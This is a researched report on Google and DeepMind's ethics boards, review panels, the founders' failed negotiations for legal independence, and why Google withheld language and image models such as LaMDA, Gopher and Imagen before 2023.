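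The panel ended with the move. DeepMind explained that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity", whereas the unit would now be part of a global effort, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*. Research Professional News also reported that the panel would close. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, dates the disbanding to April 2019, so Google apparently considered restructuring the panel first. In either case, moving the unit left the panel with nothing to review, so Google didn't have to overrule the critics on it.

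### Was the panel unfair?

Sergey Brin, Google's other cofounder, objected to the panel, and Mallaby has some reason to consider its incentives distorted. Suleyman had selected the reviewers partly for their willingness to criticise, they initially worked for nothing, and the public was becoming more hostile to technology companies. Such a reviewer may lose more by seeming too lenient towards Google than by being unfair to it. A company might reasonably ask why it should pay for criticism that its competitors don't face.

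But the panel's reports praised DeepMind Health, and they don't read like attempts to make a name by attacking Google. In 2017 the panel commended the unit for its security, for publishing its contracts and for creating simulated patient data. The security firm the panel hired found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. In 2018 the panel praised a "radical transformation" in how the unit dealt with patients and the public. If anything, the 2017 report was too lenient about the Royal Free.

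The criticism about whether Alphabet could override the unit's promises must have annoyed Google most, and it turned out to be the best founded. The panel said it did not suspect a hidden profit motive, but warned that people would suspect one if DeepMind stayed vague about its business model and its relationship with Alphabet.

Mike Bracken, one of the original nine reviewers, had the opposite complaint. He resigned in December 2017 because, several people told Hodson, he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, the outside members of a company's board, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Huppert argued that the panel offered more radical governance than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly. The 2018 report lists Bracken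 among three departing reviewers and gives no reason.

Both men were partly right. The reviewers' freedom to speak produced results where DeepMind Health could act alone. The unit put its later hospital contracts online, as the reviewers had recommended, worked through the security weaknesses and hired a new head of information governance. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better", which seems to have been true on matters of this size. Non-executive directors of the health unit might have delayed the transfer to Google or demanded conditions, though Alphabet, as the owner, could probably have replaced them.

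### The council Google cancelled

Google's next attempt was public. In the spring of 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Two appointments were controversial. Staff organised petitions, including one by Googlers Against Transphobia, and one member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter. Google dissolved the council within about ten days of announcing it.

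Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, treat this as a failure to choose the right members. They suggest that a company leave the choice to a separate formation committee with enough time and expertise, as Meta did for the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts. Better appointments might well have saved the council, but it's less clear what it would then have changed. Google had asked it only for advice, and because it was to meet just four times a year, most release decisions would have been made without it.

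The episode also showed that Google's employees had some real power. They had no formal role in the council, yet they helped get it shut down within days. The health reviewers had a budget and full freedom to speak but couldn't keep their own panel open. Schuett and colleagues list employees' threats to leave among the informal pressures that can make a company follow its board. That pressure depends on how badly the company needs its staff and whether they care about the issue.

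### Reviews inside the company

Google also reviewed projects internally against its AI Principles, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Google has described this process in general terms but doesn't routinely publish the council's decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it stopped a project or whether it treated Brain and DeepMind alike. In principle, the council was stronger than any of the outside bodies because executives can cancel a project, but they also answer for the revenue that project would have brought in.

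Google's internal review could be opaque even to the researchers under review. In 2020 managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper or remove Google's name from it. According to WIRED (2021), she addressed a written reply to "the Ether at Google" because she still didn't know who had started the process. This was a publication review, and nothing suggests that the executive council took part. But Google used it to hold back criticism of AI, which is roughly the opposite of what people usually want from an ethics board.

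DeepMind's own Institutional Review Committee oversaw the company's human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues note that the committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This is the clearest link between any of these bodies and a release decision. However, the evidence comes from DeepMind's own blog, and AlphaFold was an easier case than most because DeepMind wanted scientists to use it and had no chatbot business at stake.

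### Four tests for a board

Schuett and colleagues describe the choices a company faces when designing an ethics board. Four matter most for a lab inside a larger company: whether the board can block a decision, what it can find out, who picks its members and who can abolish it.

| Body | Power to block | Access to information | Who chose members | Who could abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Reportedly control over DeepMind's AGI, and nothing earlier | Unknown | Google, with DeepMind's involvement | Unknown; the contract may have required both sides to agree |
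| DeepMind Health's reviewers | None | Broad, with freedom to publish | DeepMind | DeepMind or Google |
| External advisory council | None | Whatever Google chose to share | Google | Google |
| Google's internal council | Yes, through its members' positions | Good in principle | Google | Google |
| DeepMind's review committee | No known veto | Good in principle | DeepMind | DeepMind or Google |

**Power to block.** Schuett and colleagues think that only a board outside the company can realistically make binding decisions, since a contract can then oblige the company to follow them. Even so, the board can't physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. A parent that expects to earn billions from a product might decide to pay. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules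 on posts and not on AI models. If Hodson's source was right, DeepMind's board was another, though over a technology that didn't exist yet. (Microsoft and OpenAI later tried a joint safety board for releases.)

**Access to information.** The health reviewers had about as much access as an outside panel can hope for. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the reviewers had "full access", and the reviewers saw unredacted contracts and sent security analysts into the data centre. Yet Quartz reported that at a 2017 press briefing they didn't seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. Some members later questioned their access. Part-time reviewers may miss what matters in the files they receive. Schuett and colleagues recommend that boards check what management tells them against other sources, such as internal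 auditors and trusted employees, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative.

**Control over membership.** In every case the company made the first appointments. Under rules agreed in 2018, the health panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers together, but DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final decision. The reviewers accepted this, along with a proposed fee of £6,157 a year and a duty to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. No single term is outrageous, but together they gave the company more influence over a panel whose main asset was its independence. Schuett and colleagues prefer boards that choose their own later members, and they would bar a company from removing members over the substance of a decision.

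Asking who could abolish each body separates them least, because the parent company could close almost all of them. Funding alone wouldn't have protected the health panel, but receiving it through a trust, several years in advance, might have helped. Meta funds its Oversight Board this way, so it can't punish an unwelcome decision by cutting next year's budget. DeepMind's reviewers depended on annual funding from the unit they reviewed, and the unit depended on Alphabet.

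Board members who can't block a decision can resign as a last resort. When Axon, an American maker of police equipment, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members publicly resigned. Bracken's reasons for resigning became public only in 2019, after DeepMind announced the health unit's move to Google.

A panel that the parent company can close may still improve a lab's everyday conduct, as the health reviewers did. For the larger promises to be kept, DeepMind would have needed rights that survived a reorganisation, and its founders spent years trying to negotiate such rights.

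## Why did DeepMind fail to win legal independence from Google?

DeepMind's founders spent about six years asking Google and its parent, Alphabet, for legal control over their lab. When the talks ended in 2021, the founders had roughly the same rights as when they started. Google owned DeepMind's past work and was paying for its future work, so it could let a round of talks fail and carry on as before. If the founders left, they would have to start again somewhere else.

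The main source on the talks is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which gives their code name as Project Mario. The magazine Colossus published an excerpt. According to The Wire, Mallaby spoke to Hassabis and more than a hundred others in and around DeepMind, including Suleyman, so the account doesn't rest on one founder's memory, though it may still lean towards DeepMind's view. Neither company has published the drafts, and Google has said only that DeepMind looked for "the best structure to achieve its goals" and that this naturally changed over time.

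The proposals differed mainly in who would make the important decisions:

| Date | Proposal | Who would have decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A standalone company inside Alphabet | DeepMind's managers, with Alphabet as owner | Alphabet executives opposed it |
| 2015 to 2016 | A "3-3-3" board | Nine people, with no majority for either company | A term sheet in 2016, but no final deal |
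| Before mid-2017 | Walking away with $5 billion | The founders and their new backers | They stayed |
| 2017 | A "global interest company" | Directors bound by a charter | Announced to staff but never created |
| 2018 | A term sheet with $15 billion over ten years | DeepMind, using Alphabet's money | Collapsed |
| 2021 | Review by a Google council | Mostly senior Google executives | Google's choice |

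### A board of nine

When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone business beside Google, as the self-driving car project now called Waymo soon did. The request was modest, since Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind and could have replaced its managers, but Alphabet executives including Ruth Porat, then the finance chief, opposed it, according to three people familiar with the effort. They considered AI too strategic to separate. They also saw that DeepMind's only customer was Google, while Waymo could expect many outside customers. DeepMind later sat under Alphabet on the organisation chart, but that gave it none of the legal protection its founders wanted.

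The more ambitious proposal was a 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both companies. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed the votes of at least two outsiders to win a dispute with the other. Alphabet would have lost the final say over a lab it had paid $650 million for. The founders would also have given up some control, because Alphabet and the outsiders together could have overruled them.

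A lot would therefore have depended on who chose the outsiders. If Alphabet had picked two of the three and they voted with it, it would have had its five votes. Neutral people were also hard to find, as the founders had just learned from the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX, after which Musk helped start a competing lab.

Mallaby dates a first term sheet to 2016. Term sheets are usually not binding until lawyers turn them into a contract, so Google kept its existing rights in the meantime. Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, then objected that AI was central to Google's products.

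This objection was serious because, under a board like the 3-3-3, people Google didn't control could have refused it technology that its search engine or voice assistant relied on. Google had a second source of AI research in Brain, which might have made it more willing to let DeepMind go. But an independent DeepMind could also have competed with Brain, with a large share of its staff trained at Google's expense.

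### The plan to walk away

DeepMind's leaders also prepared to leave Google. Mallaby describes a plan to do so with $5 billion, including $1 billion pledged by LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman. Hoffman was a slightly surprising ally because he had attended the SpaceX meeting and then supported OpenAI, and according to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that Hoffman and Musk had double-crossed him. Perhaps few other people had both that much money and an interest in AGI.

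If the founders had left, they and their new investors would have controlled what the new lab built, but they would have had no rights to DeepMind's existing work, which belonged to Google.

It's hard to say how long $5 billion would have lasted. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, about $660 million, according to its public filings. At that rate the money would have covered more than seven years. But the loss was what remained after payments from the rest of Alphabet, which accounted for all of DeepMind's revenue in the five years to 2024, and an independent lab might have lost those payments at once. Over those five years DeepMind's operations used more than $9.6 billion of Google's money, or about $1.9 billion a year. At that rate, $5 billion would have run out in under three years. (The later figures include the period after the merger with Brain, so they overstate what the old DeepMind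 would have needed.)

Hoffman's pledge was only a fifth of the target, so the plan was some way from ready. The pledge still gave the founders leverage, because an offer to help fund their next lab made a threat to resign more believable.

### The global interest company

In June 2017 DeepMind took its staff to Scotland and told them about a new structure called a global interest company. Three people familiar with the retreat separately confirmed that Hassabis and other leaders said they planned to break away from Google. The announcement was risky because Alphabet had not yet signed a final agreement. It put some pressure on Alphabet, which would disappoint hundreds of researchers if it refused, but the founders would have to explain any failure to those researchers.

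In a September 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said that DeepMind would have been a company limited by guarantee, and that the law would have required it to consider all its stakeholders when making decisions. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and it could have spent large amounts of its income on scientific and social work.

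A company limited by guarantee is a British legal form that charities and clubs often use. It normally has no shares. It has members, who promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails and who usually appoint the directors. Alphabet could not have controlled DeepMind by owning most of its shares, but it might have kept control by becoming the only member or by reserving the right to appoint the directors. Suleyman didn't say who the members would be, so it isn't clear how independent the company would have been.

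The duty to stakeholders was probably less important than the missing shares. Directors can consider the public's interests and then decide against them. A court could ask whether they had considered those interests, but it would be reluctant to choose a launch date for them. The freedom to spend income on public purposes was also limited in practice, since almost all the income came from Alphabet.

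Suleyman later tried a milder version of the idea. His next company, Inflection AI, was a public benefit corporation, an American company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he pointed to such corporations as a way for AI companies to experiment with governance and incentives. Shareholders normally still elect the directors of a public benefit corporation, whereas the structure DeepMind wanted in 2017 would have removed shareholders altogether.

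### The $15 billion term sheet

The founders seem to have come closest in 2018. Mallaby reports a new term sheet that would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. The funding would have looked generous at the time, since $1.5 billion a year was more than twice the lab's loss in 2019. DeepMind would have had much more control over its work while Alphabet kept paying for it. Alphabet would presumably have wanted a right to use the results, but any such terms aren't public.

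Ten years of promised funding would have protected DeepMind from a budget cut made in anger. It would not have made the lab fully independent, because Alphabet could have stopped paying the instalments and left DeepMind to sue. DeepMind would probably also have had to ask Alphabet for more money well before the ten years were up, since it spent more than $1.5 billion a year in the early 2020s.

The deal fell apart after John Giannandrea, who ran Google's search and AI teams, left for Apple in April 2018. Google promoted Jeff Dean, a cofounder of Google Brain, to lead its AI work. Mallaby links the collapse to these changes. If he is right, promoting a founder of DeepMind's sibling lab helped end DeepMind's best chance of independence.

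The change might have mattered because an agreement in outline depends on the executives who supported it, and a successor has no particular reason to defend it. Dean's own teams also needed researchers and chips, and Alphabet was about to promise a very large sum to a lab those teams did not control. This is an inference from Dean's position, and he may have had no objection to the deal. Pichai already had his own reasons to refuse.

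### How the talks ended

Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for outside oversight, left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy job at Google. According to The Wire's account of Mallaby's book, Hassabis quietly ousted him. The talks continued after he left, but DeepMind had one fewer founder willing to work on legal structures.

DeepMind's negotiations for more autonomy ended in April 2021, when Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. Parmy Olson reported this in The Wall Street Journal the following month. Singh (2021), retelling Olson's story in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that the options had included a partial spin-out as well as a nonprofit-style structure. In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have kept a stake in DeepMind, and its influence would have depended on the size of that stake and the rights attached to it.

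Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) identifies it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. DeepMind had proposed a board on which Alphabet would hold three of nine seats, but it had to accept one with a majority of Google executives. According to Fudzilla, which also retells the Journal's report, the council included Suleyman, who had been DeepMind's strongest advocate of outside oversight and now worked for Google.

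DeepMind presented the result more favourably. A spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "explored different structures" within Alphabet over the years and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. DeepMind did run much of its own research at the time, so this fairly described its daily work. But Alphabet could still withdraw that autonomy, a power the founders had been trying to remove.

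### Why the accounts disagree

The sources disagree about when and why the plan failed. Mallaby writes that the $15 billion deal collapsed after the 2018 promotions. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet got "cold feet" after its external advisory council fell apart in the spring of 2019. The Journal reports that the talks ended in April 2021.

These dates are consistent if the 2018 deal collapsed first, the founders kept negotiating for something weaker, the 2019 scandal made Alphabet more reluctant, and the talks formally ended in 2021. The reasons are harder to reconcile. In Mallaby's account, Pichai worried about Google's products, while the Journal's sources said Google thought a nonprofit-style structure made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. Suleyman emphasised the fear of another public row. He recalled Alphabet reacting with "This is totally nuts" and predicting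 that the same thing would happen to the global interest company.

Suleyman's explanation fits his own experience best, since he had spent two years setting up the advisory council. But he was speaking from memory more than four years later, and he said the council had nine members when Google had announced eight, so he may not have the order of events exactly right. The scandal is also a rather odd reason to refuse independence, because the protests were about Google's own choice of members, and a legally separate DeepMind might have kept Google at a distance from such disputes. Still, Alphabet's executives may simply have concluded that giving outsiders a formal role causes trouble.

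Money doesn't fully explain the refusal either, since Alphabet had been willing to discuss paying $15 billion to a more independent lab. Pichai's objection seems the most important because it would have applied in any year, and it matches other people's accounts of Alphabet's executives in 2015. The scandal and the lab's losses then gave executives who already disliked the idea more reasons to refuse.

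Hodson's article in the magazine 1843 described a contract that reportedly gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's AGI. Futurism, reporting on the article in 2019, concluded that the technology might stay in the hands of Hassabis and his team. But if the contract was that strong, the founders had less reason to spend years seeking a new structure. They may have wanted protection for the systems they were building before AGI, which the contract apparently didn't cover. They may also have doubted that the contract would hold if Alphabet challenged it. Or the source may have exaggerated, perhaps because the talks were still going on in 2019 and it helped DeepMind to look well protected. Given Mallaby's account, the last two explanations seem more likely than they did when the article came out.

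### What each side could threaten

Google's position was strong because it owned almost everything a research lab needs. It owned the intellectual property, so researchers who left would have had to leave behind their code and trained models. It also controlled the employment contracts, so the founders could not take the staff with them unless each person resigned and accepted the new lab's offer. Google owned the computing power too, and losing it was one of the main obstacles to leaving. Computing power had been the main attraction of the sale, and Hassabis had chosen Google partly because it could credibly promise enough of it.

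DeepMind could threaten Alphabet with departures and embarrassment. Departures were a believable threat because OpenAI had recruited several people who had worked at DeepMind, and some of those who left thought a nonprofit was a safer place to build AI than Alphabet. Each time Alphabet refused DeepMind a similar structure, it risked losing more researchers. A mass resignation would also have humiliated Alphabet, which said its future lay in AI. Few research labs were as famous as DeepMind after March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in front of a huge audience.

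After the Scottish retreat, Hassabis looked for more ways for DeepMind to make its mark in science, partly to strengthen its bid for autonomy, according to people aware of his efforts. He told staff to choose problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize, and the work on protein structures eventually did. Success made DeepMind more painful to lose, but it also made Alphabet less willing to give it up.

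Brain probably also weakened DeepMind's bargaining position. If DeepMind had been Google's only serious AI lab, a walkout would have left Google with very little AI research. With Brain, Google could have kept improving search and translation while it hired replacements. Keeping two labs therefore protected Google against a revolt in one of them, though it may not have planned it that way.

The founders had the most leverage before the sale, when Facebook was also bidding and Google had to offer conditions to win. After the sale, they were asking Google to give back rights it had already bought. The longer they waited, the more Google spent on the lab and used DeepMind's work in its products. Delay did Google little harm, so it never had to make a final offer.

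### What the founders concluded

Hassabis later told Mallaby that safety isn't really about governance structures, and that having a say in decisions works better. The best evidence for this view is Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind and Brain, which gave Hassabis authority over Brain's researchers as well as his own. None of the proposals in Project Mario would have done that. An independent DeepMind could have followed strict rules while Google released whatever Brain built.

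An executive inside the company can also object early, before a disagreement reaches lawyers. A respected executive who can ask for another month of testing may be more useful than a board that can only approve or reject a finished system. Alphabet refused every structure the founders proposed, so Hassabis may have decided to make the best of the influence he could get.

But this kind of influence lasts only as long as the person holds the position. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive in August 2026. The Decoder cites Semafor's report that he had already given up daily operations about a year earlier. A contract would have bound Alphabet regardless of who ran DeepMind. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, may be just as careful, but he doesn't inherit the bargaining power of a founder whose departure Google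 would have had to explain publicly.

Hassabis's influence may also have depended on the possibility that he would leave. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* cites a report in The Information that he considered quitting Google before the merger. If Pichai knew this, he gave Hassabis the combined lab partly to keep him. According to the same report, Hassabis was unhappy with the merger and with Google's emphasis on commercial products, which makes his later contentment with having a say in Google's decisions seem a little less settled.

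An executive can also change their mind. Five months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". An executive who believes that may use their influence to speed things up. An outside board might have made the same choice under pressure, but at least some of its members would have had no career at Google to protect.

Suleyman came to nearly the opposite view of the aim, but he was no more hopeful about achieving it. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent a huge part of his ten years at DeepMind trying to make outside oversight a core part of its governance, and that "Naturally, power doesn't want that." Asked for a realistic next step, he said he was "really stuck". He had supported giving academics access to models, but he worried that a doctoral student who examined one lab's secrets might soon take a job at another.

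Suleyman preferred to use the consultants whom companies already pay to attack their computer systems and look for weaknesses. These consultants have a commercial reason to keep secrets but can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard. DeepMind had also tried a less formal arrangement, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord visited almost every week for years. Suleyman thought highly of Ord but said this was not "a practical oversight mechanism". He looked to government regulation for the largest risks. The following year, Suleyman took a senior position at Microsoft.

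Hassabis hasn't given up on governance structures altogether. In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most capable models before release. At first, labs would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of its board to be independent (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), whereas outsiders would have held only a third of the seats on the 3-3-3 board.

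This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's idea that safety isn't about governance structures, unless he meant structures inside a single company. That reading makes some sense, because a board that restrained only DeepMind would have handicapped it against OpenAI, and against Brain before the merger, while a rule for every leading lab would not. He had turned down a smaller agreement of this kind around 2019, when an OpenAI executive suggested over dinner that if either lab got close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together. People familiar with the offer said OpenAI wanted to stop either lab from cutting corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to let DeepMind continue alone. At the time, he was still asking Alphabet for a legal structure that would limit what Alphabet could do.

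## Did the rivalry between Brain and DeepMind speed up releases or hold them back?

The rivalry probably had little effect either way. Both labs built large language models and kept them from the public, and there is no well-documented case of either lab rushing or blocking a launch because of the other. Google's behaviour changed when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before Google merged its labs.

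### What the labs built twice

Brain had a head start in language. In 2017 it published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. Researchers at Brain and elsewhere in Google then built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, the general-purpose model PaLM, and the text-to-image model Imagen. DeepMind built its own language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and turned Chinchilla into the chatbot Sparrow.

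The overlap was closest in chatbots. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) wrote a list of safety objectives, paid people to label the chatbot's replies against it, and trained the model to filter out bad replies. They also let LaMDA look up facts. Eight months later, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) presented Sparrow, which also had a list of rules and paid raters, and could look up facts through Google Search.

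Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that their rules for Sparrow resembled LaMDA's, but their methods differed. Raters tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time, and the team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better replies. LaMDA's team had instead chosen the best of several replies. Google therefore got two approaches to the same problem but no direct comparison, because the Sparrow team tested its chatbot against other versions of DeepMind's own model. The paper discusses LaMDA as one more published system, alongside Anthropic's and Meta's chatbots.

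This duplication used a lot of computing power. Training LaMDA occupied 1,024 of Google's specialised chips for nearly 58 days, and DeepMind trained more than 400 models for the Chinchilla study. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) describes redundancy and internal competition for computing resources. That is plausible, but it's hard to say how much computing power either lab lost to the other.

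The labs may also have been slow to benefit from each other's findings. In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported that the large models of the time had too many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text. It took the same computing power to train and did better on a wide range of tests. A month later, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or word fragments, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). PaLM was nearly eight times the size of Chinchilla but was trained on little more than half as much text.

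Google had almost certainly started training PaLM before DeepMind's paper came out, so PaLM's builders didn't simply ignore the result. But a company with a single language-model programme might have known the result before paying to train its largest model.

The labs cooperated to some extent. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, credits three engineers at Google with work on hardware efficiency and thanks others for help with JAX, a Google programming library. LaMDA's team used a different Google framework, Lingvo, so the labs shared some tools but not a common training system. The LaMDA paper also cites a DeepMind list of 21 risks from language models.

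Brain may not have had access to DeepMind's finished models. Gopher's model card, which describes the model's uses and limits, lists "DeepMind researchers" as the primary intended users. This suggests that DeepMind built Gopher for its own staff rather than as a shared resource for Google, though it doesn't prove that DeepMind refused a request from Brain. Brain had friendly contacts at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, commented on a draft of the Meena paper, and OpenAI researchers let the Imagen team use pictures from OpenAI's system.

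### The release records

The table shows each model's status up to the merger in April 2023. "General use" means the public could use the model outside small trials.

| Model | Lab | Published | General use before the merger | Reason or terms given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Brain | January 2020 | None | Safety and bias |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021, a year after the model's date | None | Needed more safety and fairness work before any application |
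| LaMDA | Brain and other Google teams | January 2022 | After about 14 months, in Bard | Not a final version; safety and factual grounding below human level |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | None | None in the paper's abstract |
| PaLM | Brain and other Google teams | April 2022 | None; selected developers got access after about 11 months | Closed source, with access through Google's systems |
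| Imagen | Brain | May 2022 | None | Misuse, social bias and unsuitable training data |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | None | Rules needed expansion before real-world use |

Google first showed LaMDA at a conference in May 2021, so the full wait before Bard was closer to 22 months. By the end of 2020 DeepMind had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, more than the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3, but outsiders didn't hear about it until its paper came out a year later.

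The two labs' records look very similar, though Brain was a little more open to releasing models. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) explained why there was no Meena demo, but added that Google might share the model within months to help other researchers. DeepMind ruled out making Gopher public. Both labs published their methods in detail. If they were racing each other, it was mainly to publish papers, which also helped OpenAI.

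### Why Google held the models back

The researchers themselves gave safety as the reason, and they backed it with specific evidence. In one test, LaMDA played Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, and about 30 percent of its replies gave facts that nobody could trace to a known source. The Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), cites an audit that found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in one of the model's sources of training pictures. The team's early tests also suggested that Imagen was biased towards showing people with lighter skin.

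Human raters clearly preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's rival system, so poor quality wasn't the reason Google withheld Imagen. The researchers' concern about safety was probably sincere, because Google would hardly have needed to publish so many of its own model's faults just to cite safety for a decision it had made on other grounds.

It's less clear that their concern decided the matter. Google eventually released a version of LaMDA to the public, although it was well known to make things up. If safety had been a firm rule, Google would have waited until the problem was largely fixed. Safety looks more like a strong preference that Google could act on while no competitor had a popular chatbot.

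Google also had its reputation to think about. VentureBeat inferred from the Meena announcement that Google didn't want an online demo connected with its brand in any way. People trust Google to give them correct answers, so a chatbot that invents facts would embarrass it more than it would embarrass a start-up. In 2022 an engineer publicly described LaMDA as conscious, and Google fired him. The episode is unlikely to have made executives keener to show LaMDA to millions of people. Protecting Google's reputation overlaps with safety, since a false answer can also harm a user. Employees cited in The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023) said Google was cautious about the technology's power and about the ethics of adding it to search.

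Google also had search revenue to protect. It sells advertisements beside lists of links, and a chatbot that gives one complete answer leaves less room for them. Search Engine Land, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that a chatbot could take visitors away from news sites and other publishers, with whom Google already had long-running disputes. Fortune (2023) contrasted Google with Microsoft, which sells office software and could more easily see how chatbots would help its business.

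Protecting search may well explain some of the delay with LaMDA, but it doesn't explain Imagen, since a picture generator isn't much of a substitute for a search engine. It also isn't an obvious reason for DeepMind's researchers to withhold Gopher, though Alphabet could have objected if they had wanted to release it.

The remaining possibility, that the rivalry left no one able to launch, has some support. Fortune (2023) reported that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products. DeepMind therefore had capable models but no obvious product to put them in. Brain was closer to the products but had to share the company's computing power and researchers with another lab. A single lab might have built a better chatbot sooner.

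But having a chatbot sooner wouldn't have helped if executives refused to release it, and Google had a working one, LaMDA, by 2021. Anthropic had also built a chatbot by 2022 without releasing it. According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch led OpenAI to rush ChatGPT's release. If Anthropic was just as cautious without a sibling lab, the rivalry between Brain and DeepMind is probably not the main reason for Google's caution.

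Concerns about safety and reputation explain most of the decisions to hold back releases, and search revenue was an additional reason in LaMDA's case. The split between the labs probably slowed Google's product development, but that doesn't mean it made Google more careful.

### The departure of LaMDA's builders

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of LaMDA's main builders, left Google in 2021, discouraged by its reluctance to take a chance on their work, according to Mogg in Digital Trends. Shazeer was also one of the inventors of the transformer. When the LaMDA paper came out in January 2022, a note beside their names said they had done the work while at Google.

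LaMDA researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer may have been too optimistic about how ready the model was. Search Engine Land suggests that Google's leaders may have thought it less ready than the researchers did, and the test results in the LaMDA paper partly support the leaders' view. But by waiting, Google helped create another competitor, because the two researchers founded Character.AI, which soon let the public talk to its chatbots.

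Restraint inside one company is weak because the parent can stop a release but can't stop the people who built the model from leaving with much of their knowledge. Google later paid heavily to bring Shazeer back, then lost him again in 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) calls that move a genuine lab-to-lab defection. Neither departure had much to do with rivalry between Brain and DeepMind, as far as anyone has reported. The 2021 dispute was between researchers and the executives above them.

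### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google also clashed with researchers who thought it wasn't cautious enough. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google Research, Brain's parent division. Managers wanted Gebru to withdraw a paper about the dangers of large language models or publish it without Google's name. Those dangers included the models' cost, their biases and the difficulty of checking the text they learn from.

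Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google cut off her access and told her it was accepting her resignation. She said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google Research, told staff in a message that the authors had sent the paper for review only a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had demanded the names of everyone who had reviewed it and had threatened to leave.

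Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If so, she may have broken a security rule while trying to document a real grievance, and an outsider can't easily tell which mattered more to Google.

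Even if Google's account is accurate, the episode reflects poorly on how it handled criticism. Late submissions are common in research, and a company that wanted the criticism could have asked for a revised paper. Within three months, Google had lost both leaders of the team responsible for finding problems with its AI.

Gebru's and Mitchell's ideas remained in use at Google after they left. The Gopher model card follows a format from Mitchell and colleagues, and the description of its training data follows one from Gebru and colleagues. The Imagen paper cites the disputed paper when explaining that the model inherits the biases of large language models. So a year and a half after Gebru left, Google was using her argument as part of its reason not to release Imagen.

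One reading is that Google could tolerate warnings about a particular model it didn't plan to sell, but not general criticism of a technology it was starting to use in search. Having two labs may also have given some protection to research on the harms of language models, though not to the researchers who were dismissed. DeepMind kept publishing on those harms after the dismissals, and Google's researchers continued to cite that work.

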